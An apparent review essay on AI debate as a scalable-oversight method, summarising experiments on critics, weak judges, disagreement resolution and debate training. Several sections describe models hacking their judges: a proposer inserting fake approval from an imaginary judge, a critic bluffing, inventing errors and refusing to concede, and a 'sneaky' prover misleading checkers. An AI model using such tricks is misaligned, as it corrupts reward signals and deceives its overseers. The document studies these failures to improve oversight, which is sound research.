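In open consultancy, judges accepted the consultant's answer about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they rejected many more of the wrong answers, but they also rejected more of the right ones. Suppose a model gives 84 right answers and 16 wrong ones. A judge who hears only the model accepts 80 of the right answers and rejects 2 of the wrong ones, so 82 verdicts are correct. A judge who also hears an opponent accepts 74 of the right answers and rejects 8 of the wrong ones, so 82 verdicts are again correct. Adding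 the opponent reduces the number of wrong answers the judge accepts from 14 to 8, but doesn't change the judge's accuracy.

Researchers who care about wrong answers getting through therefore need another measure. One is macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong answers and averages the two scores. For each kind of answer,

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{2h + f + m}$$

Here *h* is the number of answers of that kind that the judge labels correctly, *m* is the number it misses, and *f* is the number of other answers it wrongly gives the same label.

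If 80 of 100 answers are right, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 80%. Its F1 is 0.89 on right answers but 0 on wrong ones, because it never identifies any, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.44. A judge who approves 65 of the right answers and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones also has an accuracy of 80%, but its macro-F1 is 0.73.

### A critic that is free to agree

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results from debates in which debaters chose their own positions on coding and reasoning problems. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to accept an argument that sounded plausible.

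Their next experiments, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), used a different format and had better results. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy, the critic, reads the solution and gives reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with it. After two more rounds of speeches, a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The judge sees the whole problem and solution, and neither copy has to defend an answer it would not have chosen.

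The team used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. The gap in ability between a model and its judge was sometimes large. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles alone, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. In June, the team added competition mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). The table gives the judges' macro-F1 in four formats. The last column gives the percentage-point gain in ordinary accuracy from consultancy to full debate.

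| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's first message | Full debate | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 | 10.8 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 | 10.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | 7.6 |
| Code | GPT-OSS 120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 1.3 |
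| Code | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 | 2.5 |
| Mathematics | GPT-OSS 120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 | 5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 | 1.5 |

Debate was significantly better than consultancy in five of the eight rows. The exceptions are GPT-OSS on code and the smaller Qwen pair on both its tasks. On code and logic, the three pairs that benefited gained 14 to 16 points of macro-F1, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. The larger Qwen pair's gain on code fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, because consultancy then worked better.

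The mathematics results look less impressive when compared with those of a judge who sees only the solution. All three judges did worse when they also heard the model defend its solution. The transcripts, as the team reads them, suggest that consultancy led judges to agree with wrong solutions more often. Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in people, and here it arises without any special training to persuade. Part of debate's gain over consultancy therefore comes from consultancy making the judges worse. Compared with seeing only the solution, full debate in mathematics raised the larger Qwen pair's score by 5 points, made almost no difference to GPT-OSS, and lowered the smaller Qwen pair's score by 5 points. On code and logic, though, the three pairs that benefited also did 15 to 19 points better than with the solution alone.

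A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 favours judges who give a balanced mix of verdicts, even if they are guessing. He was right about the measure. If half of the solutions are correct, a judge who approves 50% of all solutions at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, and one who approves 90% at random has 0.40. Elasky and colleagues replied with the accuracy figures in the table and with another measure that gives every random judge the same score. Both support debate over consultancy in the same five cases, although the gains in accuracy are mostly smaller.

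### When the critic knows better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split on code and logic to whether the critic has what they call a usable advantage. The critic must tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge does when it sees only the solution, and the judge must use what the critic offers. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic had almost no advantage. Its macro-F1 was 0.7 points above the judge's for the smaller Qwen pair and slightly below it for GPT-OSS.

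A judge doesn't need a critic if it is already as good as the critic at spotting mistakes. Debate didn't always help, even when the debater was the stronger model. GPT-OSS 120B solved 67.7% of the programming problems and its judge solved 59.0%, but the pair did not benefit from debate. All the debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, including those in the pairs that did not benefit, so that advantage wasn't enough either.

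Developers who have some problems with known answers can test for this advantage before they use debate. But the evidence for this condition comes from five pairs of models, and the pairs that met it were also the most capable, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the critic's advantage from that of general ability. The mathematics results also show that debate can beat consultancy without beating the judge's own reading of the solution.

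### Why the first message was enough

For the pairs that benefited from debate on code and logic, the judge reached the same verdict after the critic's first message as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The rebuttals made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round of debate and three.

Part of the reason is that the critic decides whether it agrees before the speeches begin, and its first message gives its verdict and reasons. In these tasks one good reason can be decisive, because a program is wrong if it fails on a single valid input, and a proposed rule for a grid puzzle is wrong if it fails to fit even one of the examples. Once the critic has named that input or example, the proposer has little to add that would help the judge.

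This limits what we can conclude from the result about the theory of debate. In the example of the 1,024 expenses, the later rounds make the judge's work manageable by narrowing a large dispute to one receipt. In this experiment, the critic could usually point straight to the mistake. The researcher who questioned macro-F1 also said the procedure sounded like "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it isn't adversarial, since the critic may side with the proposer. Their experiment is good evidence for the value of an independent second opinion, but it doesn't show much about whether two opponents who are each trying to win will reveal the truth.

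### Checking a critique and trusting it

Suppose a judge working alone labels 70 of 100 solutions correctly, and a critic labels 85 correctly. If the judge repeats the critic's verdicts, it will also get 85 right and make the same 15 mistakes. A judge that tests each criticism could catch some of those mistakes and do better than either alone.

To see which of these the judges were doing, Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts and counted how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. The larger Qwen judge did so in 98% of them after a full debate on code. The GPT-OSS judge did so in 82% after consultancy but only 31% after debate, and in 16% when it saw only the critic's first message. It had started to summarise the critic's opinion instead of examining the solution. Qwen3 4B changed in the same way, but to a lesser degree.

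The team first concluded that checking separated the successful judges from the others, but in June it wrote that judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic much of the time. A model can write out a derivation and still finish with the critic's answer. The evidence favours the later view. In the pairs where debate helped on code and logic, the judges' macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's, as it would if they had repeated the critic's answers. The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected because the problems that fool a critic tend to be harder, but a judge that relied on its own work should have resisted more of the critic's mistakes.

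If the judge only repeats the critic, a developer could drop the judge and use the critic's verdict directly, which would be fine as long as the critic is honest and accurate. A separate judge is meant to guard against a critic that is dishonest or inaccurate, and it can't do that if it accepts whatever the critic says. The critic and judge also came from the same model family in every pair, so they may tend to miss the same errors.

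### Arguing against one's own position

The case for adversarial debate depends on truth being easier to defend than falsehood. Kenton and colleagues found some support for this, as all their debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer. But, as with Khan and colleagues' debaters, RLHF may have made these models worse at arguing for wrong answers.

Lying also usually involves saying something one does not believe, and a debater assigned the wrong answer may believe it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore measured debaters' own positions first. They asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, about moral dilemmas and contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They asked each question five times, asked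 it again in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's position stayed the same after the rewording. The models then debated one another on both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

All four models won more often when they argued for their own position. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments that the same model had written for each side, it tended to prefer the one against the model's position. It rated these arguments as clearer and more relevant, and they cited more evidence. People often tell longer and more elaborate stories when they lie, and Carro and colleagues suggest this as an analogy, but they are unsure whether it applies to language models.

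They take the win rates as support for the premise behind debate. This seems too strong. The questions were subjective, so there was no answer key to check whether the winning side was right. A sincere debater can also be wrong, and if both debaters hold the same false belief, the one assigned the truth has to argue against its own position.

Another, simpler explanation for the win rates is that a debater arguing for its own position was often telling the judge what it already thought. The judge chose the same side of a question about 84% of the time, whichever models were debating, so its own opinion seems to have mattered a great deal. Models trained on similar text probably also have similar moral views. This would also explain why the advantage disappeared when GPT-5 rated the quality of the arguments instead of choosing a winner.

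Before some debates, the models could choose which side to defend. They often switched to the judge's side when told that the judge was likely to disagree with them, but rarely when told nothing about the judge. A model debating to win may therefore start by giving up its own view, much as a sycophantic assistant does. When debaters took turns, the judge also favoured the second speaker in five of the six model pairings.

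### Looking for the source of the disagreement

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces competitive debate with a procedure that borrows from mediation, in which a third party helps people settle a dispute instead of ruling on it. Two models that have given different answers look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. Each then decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. They continue until they agree, for up to five turns, and a weaker judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

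The researchers tested this on 620 very difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models had been right. The judges were GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, which on their own answered only about 20% of these questions correctly. The table gives average accuracy over three benchmarks and both judges. The column for the stronger model shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 or Kimi K2 Thinking was right at the start.

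| Models | Stronger model | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Average | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution, a collaborative exchange, beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons and by 12.9 points on average. Debate did about as well as tossing a coin between the two models' answers, which would have been right half the time. A judge who always accepted the stronger model's original answer would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than with disagreement resolution. Disagreement resolution beat this rule only for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, and with GPT-4o and Claude it did worse than double consultancy, which involves no exchange.

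The judge contributed almost nothing to these results. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, the judge accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. If *P*_right is the chance that the models agree on the right answer, *P*_split the chance that they still disagree at the end, and *q* the judge's chance of choosing correctly between two answers, then roughly

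$$\text{accuracy} = P_{\text{right}} + q\,P_{\text{split}}$$

In debate, neither side can change its answer, so *P*_split is 1 and accuracy is *q*. If *q* is the same in both procedures, disagreement resolution is more accurate than debate whenever the share of agreements that are right is greater than *q*. That share must exceed 50% if the judge can only guess, and 75% if the judge picks the right side 75% of the time. This fits the results of Jiang and colleagues, who varied the judge for GPT-4o and Claude and found that disagreement resolution was 6.3 points better than debate with the weakest judges but about 3 points worse with stronger ones.

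Most of the remaining errors are what the researchers call agreement traps, in which the model that had been right gives up its answer and both end up wrong. GPT-4o switched answers especially often, in about 86% of its turns, and more than a third of all its turns were switches from the right answer to the wrong one. Whether collaboration works therefore depends on how well models accept good arguments and resist bad ones, and many do this poorly.

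Whether a debate helps the judge also depends on the models' honesty. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to find the right answer, and they say that a dishonest model would be a problem for their procedure as well as for debate. It may be a worse problem for their procedure, because a dishonest model only has to persuade its partner, and the judge will then almost always accept what they agree on. In a debate, the opponent has no reason to concede.

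## Does training models through debate make their answers more reliable?

Most debate experiments so far have used ordinary assistants that were not trained to debate. The 2018 proposal was to train models through debate and then use them without it, so the test is whether this training makes their answers correct more often. Early studies mostly measured instead whether a judge picks the right side more often after reading debates between trained models.

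### Early attempts

In 2023, a researcher at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train versions of Claude 2 to debate questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, before a judge that could not read the passage. Each debater wrote one statement without seeing its opponent's. Training made the debaters more persuasive, but the judge was not clearly more accurate with stronger debaters. Training the judge on questions with known answers raised its accuracy on new questions from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained on the same questions but without reading any arguments, stayed at about 67%.

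*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that training the debaters made the judge 4 points more accurate. The team trained Llama 3 8B on the same kind of question with a variant of DPO, rewarding each debater according to the judge's confidence in its side. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which the team had fine-tuned on earlier human verdicts because the ordinary version agreed with consultants 72% of the time. During training, the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% to 67%. After the team trained a consultant as well, the judge accepted its answers 50% of the time, up from 36%, but was no more accurate.

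After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself. Debaters that did better with the trained judge also did better with GPT-4o, which was not used in training (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so part of what they had learned apparently worked only on the judge used to train them.

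Refutation seems to have contributed little. Averaged over training, judges were right 77% of the time after debate, 75% after double consultancy, which has no rebuttals, and 68% after ordinary consultancy. Debates worked just as well when each side spoke only once and so could not reply. Even the 2-point advantage over double consultancy may not come from refutation, because the consultants had trained without an opponent and may have learned worse habits. An opponent can therefore improve training without refuting anything, because a baseless claim looks weak next to a well-supported one.

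### Rewarding decisions that are easy to justify

Researchers have also rewarded justification more directly, in a medical study without language models. Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, used the records of 18,585 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They trained a program to choose doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure, with the reward

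$$r = (1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\,r_{\text{debate}}$$

The outcome reward depends on how the patient fares. The debate reward depends on whether a judge finds the program's choice better supported than that of another program trained on outcomes alone. Two debaters take turns revealing three facts each from the 44 in the patient's record, and the judge sees only those six. Raising λ, which gives justification more weight, led the judge to prefer the program's choices more often, usually with slightly worse estimated outcomes.

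With six random facts, the judge picked the doctor's treatment over a random alternative 65% of the time. When a trained debater chose six facts in favour of the doctor's treatment, the judge picked it nearly 90% of the time. This partly measures persuasion, since the debater argued only for the right side. In a harder test, a new opponent was trained to mislead the judge. It brought the judge's accuracy down to 38% against a program that had trained alone, but accuracy stayed at about 85% against programs that had trained through debate. The comparison is not quite even, because the program that had trained alone had to present all its facts before the opponent chose any. The judge's preferences were also artificial, because the study assumed that a human judge would always prefer what the doctor had done. A "justified" treatment therefore meant one that resembled the doctor's.

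In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write solutions that are easy to check. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover earned rewards for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. Over training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, which suggests that the solutions had become clearer in general, not just to the verifier.

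However, people got worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same procedure also produces a model that is better at misleading them. A developer can discard that model but has to know which one it is. The verifier also needs to learn what a correct solution looks like. A prover trained to be both clear and correct will presumably be less accurate than one trained only to be correct.

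### Debate against a fixed judge

Both studies of debate on QuALITY assigned each debater a side, so the models learned to argue without choosing their own answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the model choose its answer and measured how often it was right.

The Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that did not change during training. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out test problems. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of the experiment the judge was weaker than the model it was grading.

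In the RLAIF runs, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether her final answer was right. In the debate runs, the same model also played Bob, who read Alice's solution and wrote a short critique before the judge decided. The judge gave eight separate verdicts each time. If six favoured Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Alice and Bob could reason privately first, but the judge saw only what they chose to show. In the RLVR run, a program compared Alice's answer with the known one, which shows roughly how much the model could learn from a judge that made no mistakes. In the other runs, the researchers used the known answers only to measure accuracy.

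| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% | Stays near the peak |
| Known answers (RLVR) | 77.3% | Levels off |

The share of the gap between RLAIF and RLVR that debate closed is

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

A gain of about 2 points is still small, and less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. The paper reports a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation counts several attempts at the same problem as independent. The 45% is a rough estimate because the debate result combines four runs with different word limits and prompts, the RLAIF result combines three, and RLVR had only one run.

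### Why lasting accuracy matters more than the peak

The researchers had to check the model's answers against known answers to find the peak accuracy in each run. A developer who uses an AI judge because there are no known answers cannot do this. The reward wouldn't reveal the peak either, because in the RLAIF runs it kept rising while accuracy fell. The developer would probably train for too long and release a model that was worse than an earlier version. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak, so the choice of when to stop training mattered much less.

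To track judge hacking, the team measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and *c* and *d* are the numbers of right and wrong answers it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1. A judge that guesses at random scores about 0 no matter how often it accepts answers, so MCC avoids the problem with macro-F1.

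Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the wrong ones. The judge's MCC is then 0.61. If Alice learns to sound more convincing, and the judge accepts 68 right answers and 24 wrong ones, her reward rises from 72% to 92% but the judge's MCC falls to 0.29. The MCC also detects hacking by Bob. If he persuades the judge to reject most answers, so that it accepts only 20 right ones and 1 wrong one, the MCC is 0.28.

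The judge's MCC fell steadily in the RLAIF runs but stayed stable for much longer under debate. Some of this stability may be unrelated to Bob's arguments, because the debate runs also learned more slowly, which could by itself delay judge hacking. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players in balance, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. The paper reports no RLAIF run at the lower rate.

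### What Alice learned without an opponent

In the RLAIF runs, Alice learned to add comments to her solutions, written as if by the judge or an imaginary Bob, saying that the reasoning was sound. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. She also used an authoritative tone, took unjustified shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge itself had not changed.

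In one example, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice reasoned that each of the first seven letters is either still on the pile or not, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible orders. She overlooked that letter 9 might already have been typed or might arrive at any point in the afternoon, which brings the total to 704. Her solution included an imaginary Bob who could find no flaws and an imaginary judge who found the logic clean. The real judge repeated her argument and accepted it.

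A trick for convincing the judge works on almost any problem, while a mathematical method works on only some. When a model was trained on a fifth of the problems, its ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than its ability to solve them. If tricking the judge earns a reward on even a few problems, training could therefore worsen the model's behaviour much more widely.

Two simpler remedies failed. In one, the judge compared two of Alice's solutions and chose the better one, but she learned to exploit the judge even faster. In the other, Alice had to write her solution in short numbered steps, which should have made it easier to check, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

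### What Bob learned

With Bob present, Alice stopped impersonating the judge, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. Bob's behaviour was more mixed, but he often pointed to steps that Alice really had skipped or claims she had not supported. In one debate, Alice found the minimum of an expression using a value the variables could never produce. Bob explained this in a few sentences, and the judge ruled against her.

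Bob also complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These objections sometimes won him a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. In a logarithm problem, Alice gave a correct solution and properly ruled out a special case, but Bob claimed her treatment of that case was contradictory. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected his claim.

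Early in training, Bob often conceded that Alice was right. By the end he rarely did, even when his instructions described him as an "Honest Broker" whose duty was to confirm correct solutions. He ended up behaving the same way when his instructions told him to give the strongest evidence against Alice. His reward depended only on the judge rejecting her answer, so conceding lowered his reward whether or not she was right.

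Bob's critiques also had to be short. In preliminary runs without a word limit, they grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper. Bob has a natural advantage because he can fit his attack to Alice's solution, while she has to prepare for any attack he might make. Limits of 50 to 150 words kept the game balanced, though at 150 words he used more bold text and emphatic language and sometimes won too often.

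Kenton and colleagues conclude that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. Debate without the word limit did not work in this experiment, so the benefit was shown only for debate with a carefully restricted critic. The limit also has a drawback, because some errors take more than 150 words to explain and the critic may fail to expose them.

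### Weaker judges and players told to lie

To see how much the result depends on the judge, the team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Its MCC was most stable when Alice could reply to Bob's critique, less stable with the critique alone, and least stable with no debate. Accuracy followed the same order. With a reply from Alice, the weakened judge led to almost the same accuracy as the normal judge with only a critique. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, her reply made no difference.

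This supports the idea that more debate can make up for a worse judge, but the debates were unpleasant to read. Bob bluffed constantly, inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. Alice answered with capital letters and accusations, but her reply still seemed to bring the judge back to the mathematical details.

The researchers also told Alice to give convincing wrong answers. At first she did, though she sometimes revealed the deception by mentioning her instructions. But wrong answers earned less reward on average, so she gradually stopped following the instructions, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as without them. The same happened under RLAIF, though debate again did better. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive during training might be harder to correct than one told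 to deceive.

When Bob was instead told to mislead the weakened judge, he invented arithmetic errors, and the judge often believed him. Training did not stop him. Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob, so debate training can produce better answers even when the critic is dishonest.

### How accuracy can rise while judging gets worse

Another group, which trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time, saw this even more clearly. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, and their main judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. They compared debate with RLVR and with consultancy, in which the judge saw only the proposer's solution. In the runs they showed, which used a single random seed, accuracy rose with all three rewards. With the Llama judge, debate did better than consultancy but worse than RLVR.

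In the longer of the two debate formats, however, the judge's verdicts became much worse after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It sometimes began by agreeing with the proposer, then called the solution incorrect in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

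The proposer can still learn from a harsh judge. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and later accepts only 20% and 5%. Right solutions still earn more on average, and they keep that advantage in training because the researchers' method scores each solution against the average for other attempts at the same problem. But the advantage shrinks from 50 percentage points to 15, and it would vanish if the critic won every time. This may be why accuracy collapsed when Bob had no word limit.

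The two groups' results are closer than they look, because Kenton and colleagues saw the same kind of judge hacking by the critic until they restricted it. The other group allowed its critic up to 768 tokens per speech, several times the strictest limits Kenton and colleagues set, and always let it speak last. Its main judge was also much weaker than theirs. Any of these differences could explain why its critic gained an advantage, and no experiment has tested them separately.

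Kenton and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that the other group limited the length of its model's reasoning to leave room for improvement, because the model could already solve most of the problems before training. Some of the gain in accuracy may have come from learning to reason more briefly. When the other group used Qwen3-30B as the judge too, debate had no clear advantage over consultancy, because that judge could already recognise nearly all the right solutions at the start. Both Alice and Bob had more to learn on Google DeepMind's problems, which were harder.

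### Does the critic need to learn?

Training both players is expensive and hard to keep stable, so it would be simpler to use a critic that stays fixed during training. In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, fixed critics gave results similar to RLAIF or worse. Kenton and colleagues take this as a sign that the critic, Bob, must train along with Alice, but they give few details of these runs.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, came to a more doubtful view in 2026 by using a stand-in for training. Instead of updating a model, its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, more than 52,000 texts per problem. They then calculated what would happen if each player drew several of these at random and kept the one that the judge scored most favourably. If the solutions have ranks from 1 (worst) to *N* (best),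 the chance of ending up with the one of rank *k* after *n* draws is

$$P(k) = \left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 possible solutions, drawing ten instead of one raises the chance of getting the judge's favourite from 2% to about 18%. Researchers can use extra draws to strengthen the proposer and the critic separately and see what each contributes.

One experiment used 28 questions, made up of programming problems, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and formal proofs in the language Lean, with a weaker open model as the judge. Choosing programs by the judge's score alone lowered their accuracy, even though the judge approved more of them. On the grid puzzles, the same method raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding an ordinary critic generally improved accuracy. Adding a reply from the proposer improved it further on programs and puzzles but reduced it on proofs.

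Longer debates also use more computation, which might have explained the gains. When the researchers instead had the proposer generate longer reasoning, it did worse than debate on programs and puzzles but better on proofs.

Strengthening the critic made almost no difference to accuracy on any of the tasks. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that an untrained critic can already give a weaker judge a better basis for rewards. But Arcadia Alignment's researchers call their result inconclusive, because an ordinary critic had often already raised accuracy close to its limit and they had too few questions to detect a small effect. Their critics also had no private reasoning, so a critic would sometimes announce several flaws and withdraw them before finding a real one, and by then the judge no longer trusted it.

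This approach also can't reproduce the way training can spread a trick from one question to all the others, because it chooses separately for each question among texts the model already writes. Alice's habit of impersonating the judge grew through this kind of spread. An ordinary critic might be enough against a proposer that chooses from only ten attempts, but fail against one that has learned over thousands of attempts how to get past it. That would reconcile the two results, though neither team has tested it directly.

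### Better answers and more honest arguments

There is now fairly good evidence that debate can improve a model's answers, at least in mathematics and with a weak judge. In both training experiments, accuracy was higher with debate than with a weak judge alone, and the advantage lasted in the Google DeepMind experiment. However, debate could improve answers without making the model's arguments more honest.

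The evidence on honesty is much less favourable. Alice became more honest in one respect, since she stopped inventing approval from the judge, but Bob became less honest as training went on. He conceded less often when she was right, learned to nitpick, and learned to lie when the judge was weak. The other group's critic also became less honest. The original proposal relied on honesty being the best strategy, but in these experiments a critic with no truthful objection did better by making one up than by admitting there was none.

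Part of the problem is that convincing the judge of the truth is hard. Kenton and colleagues trained Bob separately with known answers. He learned to do well when he only had to say whether Alice was right, but he improved slowly when he had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The judge responded to his arguments too little or too inconsistently for him to get much reward from knowing the answer.

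Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a dishonest Bob. When the trained model is in use, they would keep only Alice's first answer from the debate. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, Bob's objections matter only because they push Alice to be right. This is reasonable if debate is just a way to produce a reward, but it means giving up the hope that a person could learn the truth by reading the debate.

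Alice and Bob are the same model with different instructions, so the model that answers users has also been rewarded for bluffing. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that a model rewarded for cheating in training may become more willing to cheat elsewhere, and they see preventing this as the main purpose of debate. Rewarding Bob's tricks raises the same worry. Using separate models for the two roles would reduce the risk but require twice the memory, and neither experiment tested whether the critic's habits appear in ordinary answers.

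These results also do not show that Alice's reasons became better justifications. The judge had to decide whether her final answer was right, and the researchers measured only whether it was. A solution with faulty reasoning and a correct answer therefore counted as a success, as it does under RLVR. This also made the judge's work harder. When Bob exposed a bad step, the answer might still be right, so the judge could not simply reject the solution and might have to solve the problem itself.

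Debate also gives an accurate reward only if both sides try to win, so a model could undermine it by avoiding certain strategies during training. This possibility is the main gap in the safety case sketch.

Developers most need an AI judge for tasks that have no answer key, such as open-ended research and questions of value. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive nonsense to be harder to recognise in these tasks than in mathematics, where a judge can often recalculate the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on such tasks by training with small models and having a stronger model, not used in training, assess the results. This test would not reveal whether the trained model had learned to exploit biases that the stronger model shares with the judge used in training.

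## Do stated reasons and multi-agent debate make answers more reliable in use?

Outside these experiments, a user usually reads one model's answer and its reasons, with no critic to challenge them. Those reasons pass the judge test only if they help the user tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than just raising trust in every answer.

### Trust in a single answer

*Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu et al., 2024) tested whether people notice false reasons. The 99 participants imagined they were reporters choosing a headline and read suggestions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with explanations in different styles. For one style, the researchers told the model to give a false explanation. Participants rated each response separately, then ranked several by how much they trusted them.

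In the separate ratings, trust averaged close to 4 out of 5, and the style of explanation made no significant difference (*p* = 0.60). In the rankings, participants placed false explanations below ordinary ones but above responses that gave no reasons and said only that the model had thought carefully. Some participants disliked that assurance, which may explain the low ranking of those responses more than the lack of reasons does.

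RLHF raters also compare replies side by side, while users mostly see one at a time. A reward model might therefore learn to give lower scores to false reasons that users would accept. But the experiment can't show whether anyone's trust was deserved, because a headline has no right answer.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers check factual claims, which do have right answers, using either a search engine or a language model's explanations. The explanations made people more efficient, but people relied on them too much when the explanations were wrong. Si and colleagues conclude that explanations may not be a reliable substitute for reading the retrieved passages, especially when mistakes would have serious consequences.

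Their models are now old, but a much larger experiment with newer ones is no more reassuring. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could shift average belief substantially in both directions, and truth had no consistent advantage. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards than people who heard the case against it.

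The researchers had told the models that they could lie, so the results show what a persuasive model can do rather than how an ordinary assistant behaves. Arguing for the truth also had some advantages. Arguments against the conspiracy produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of the arguments for it. The arguments against the conspiracy also considerably improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while the arguments for it had little effect on them.

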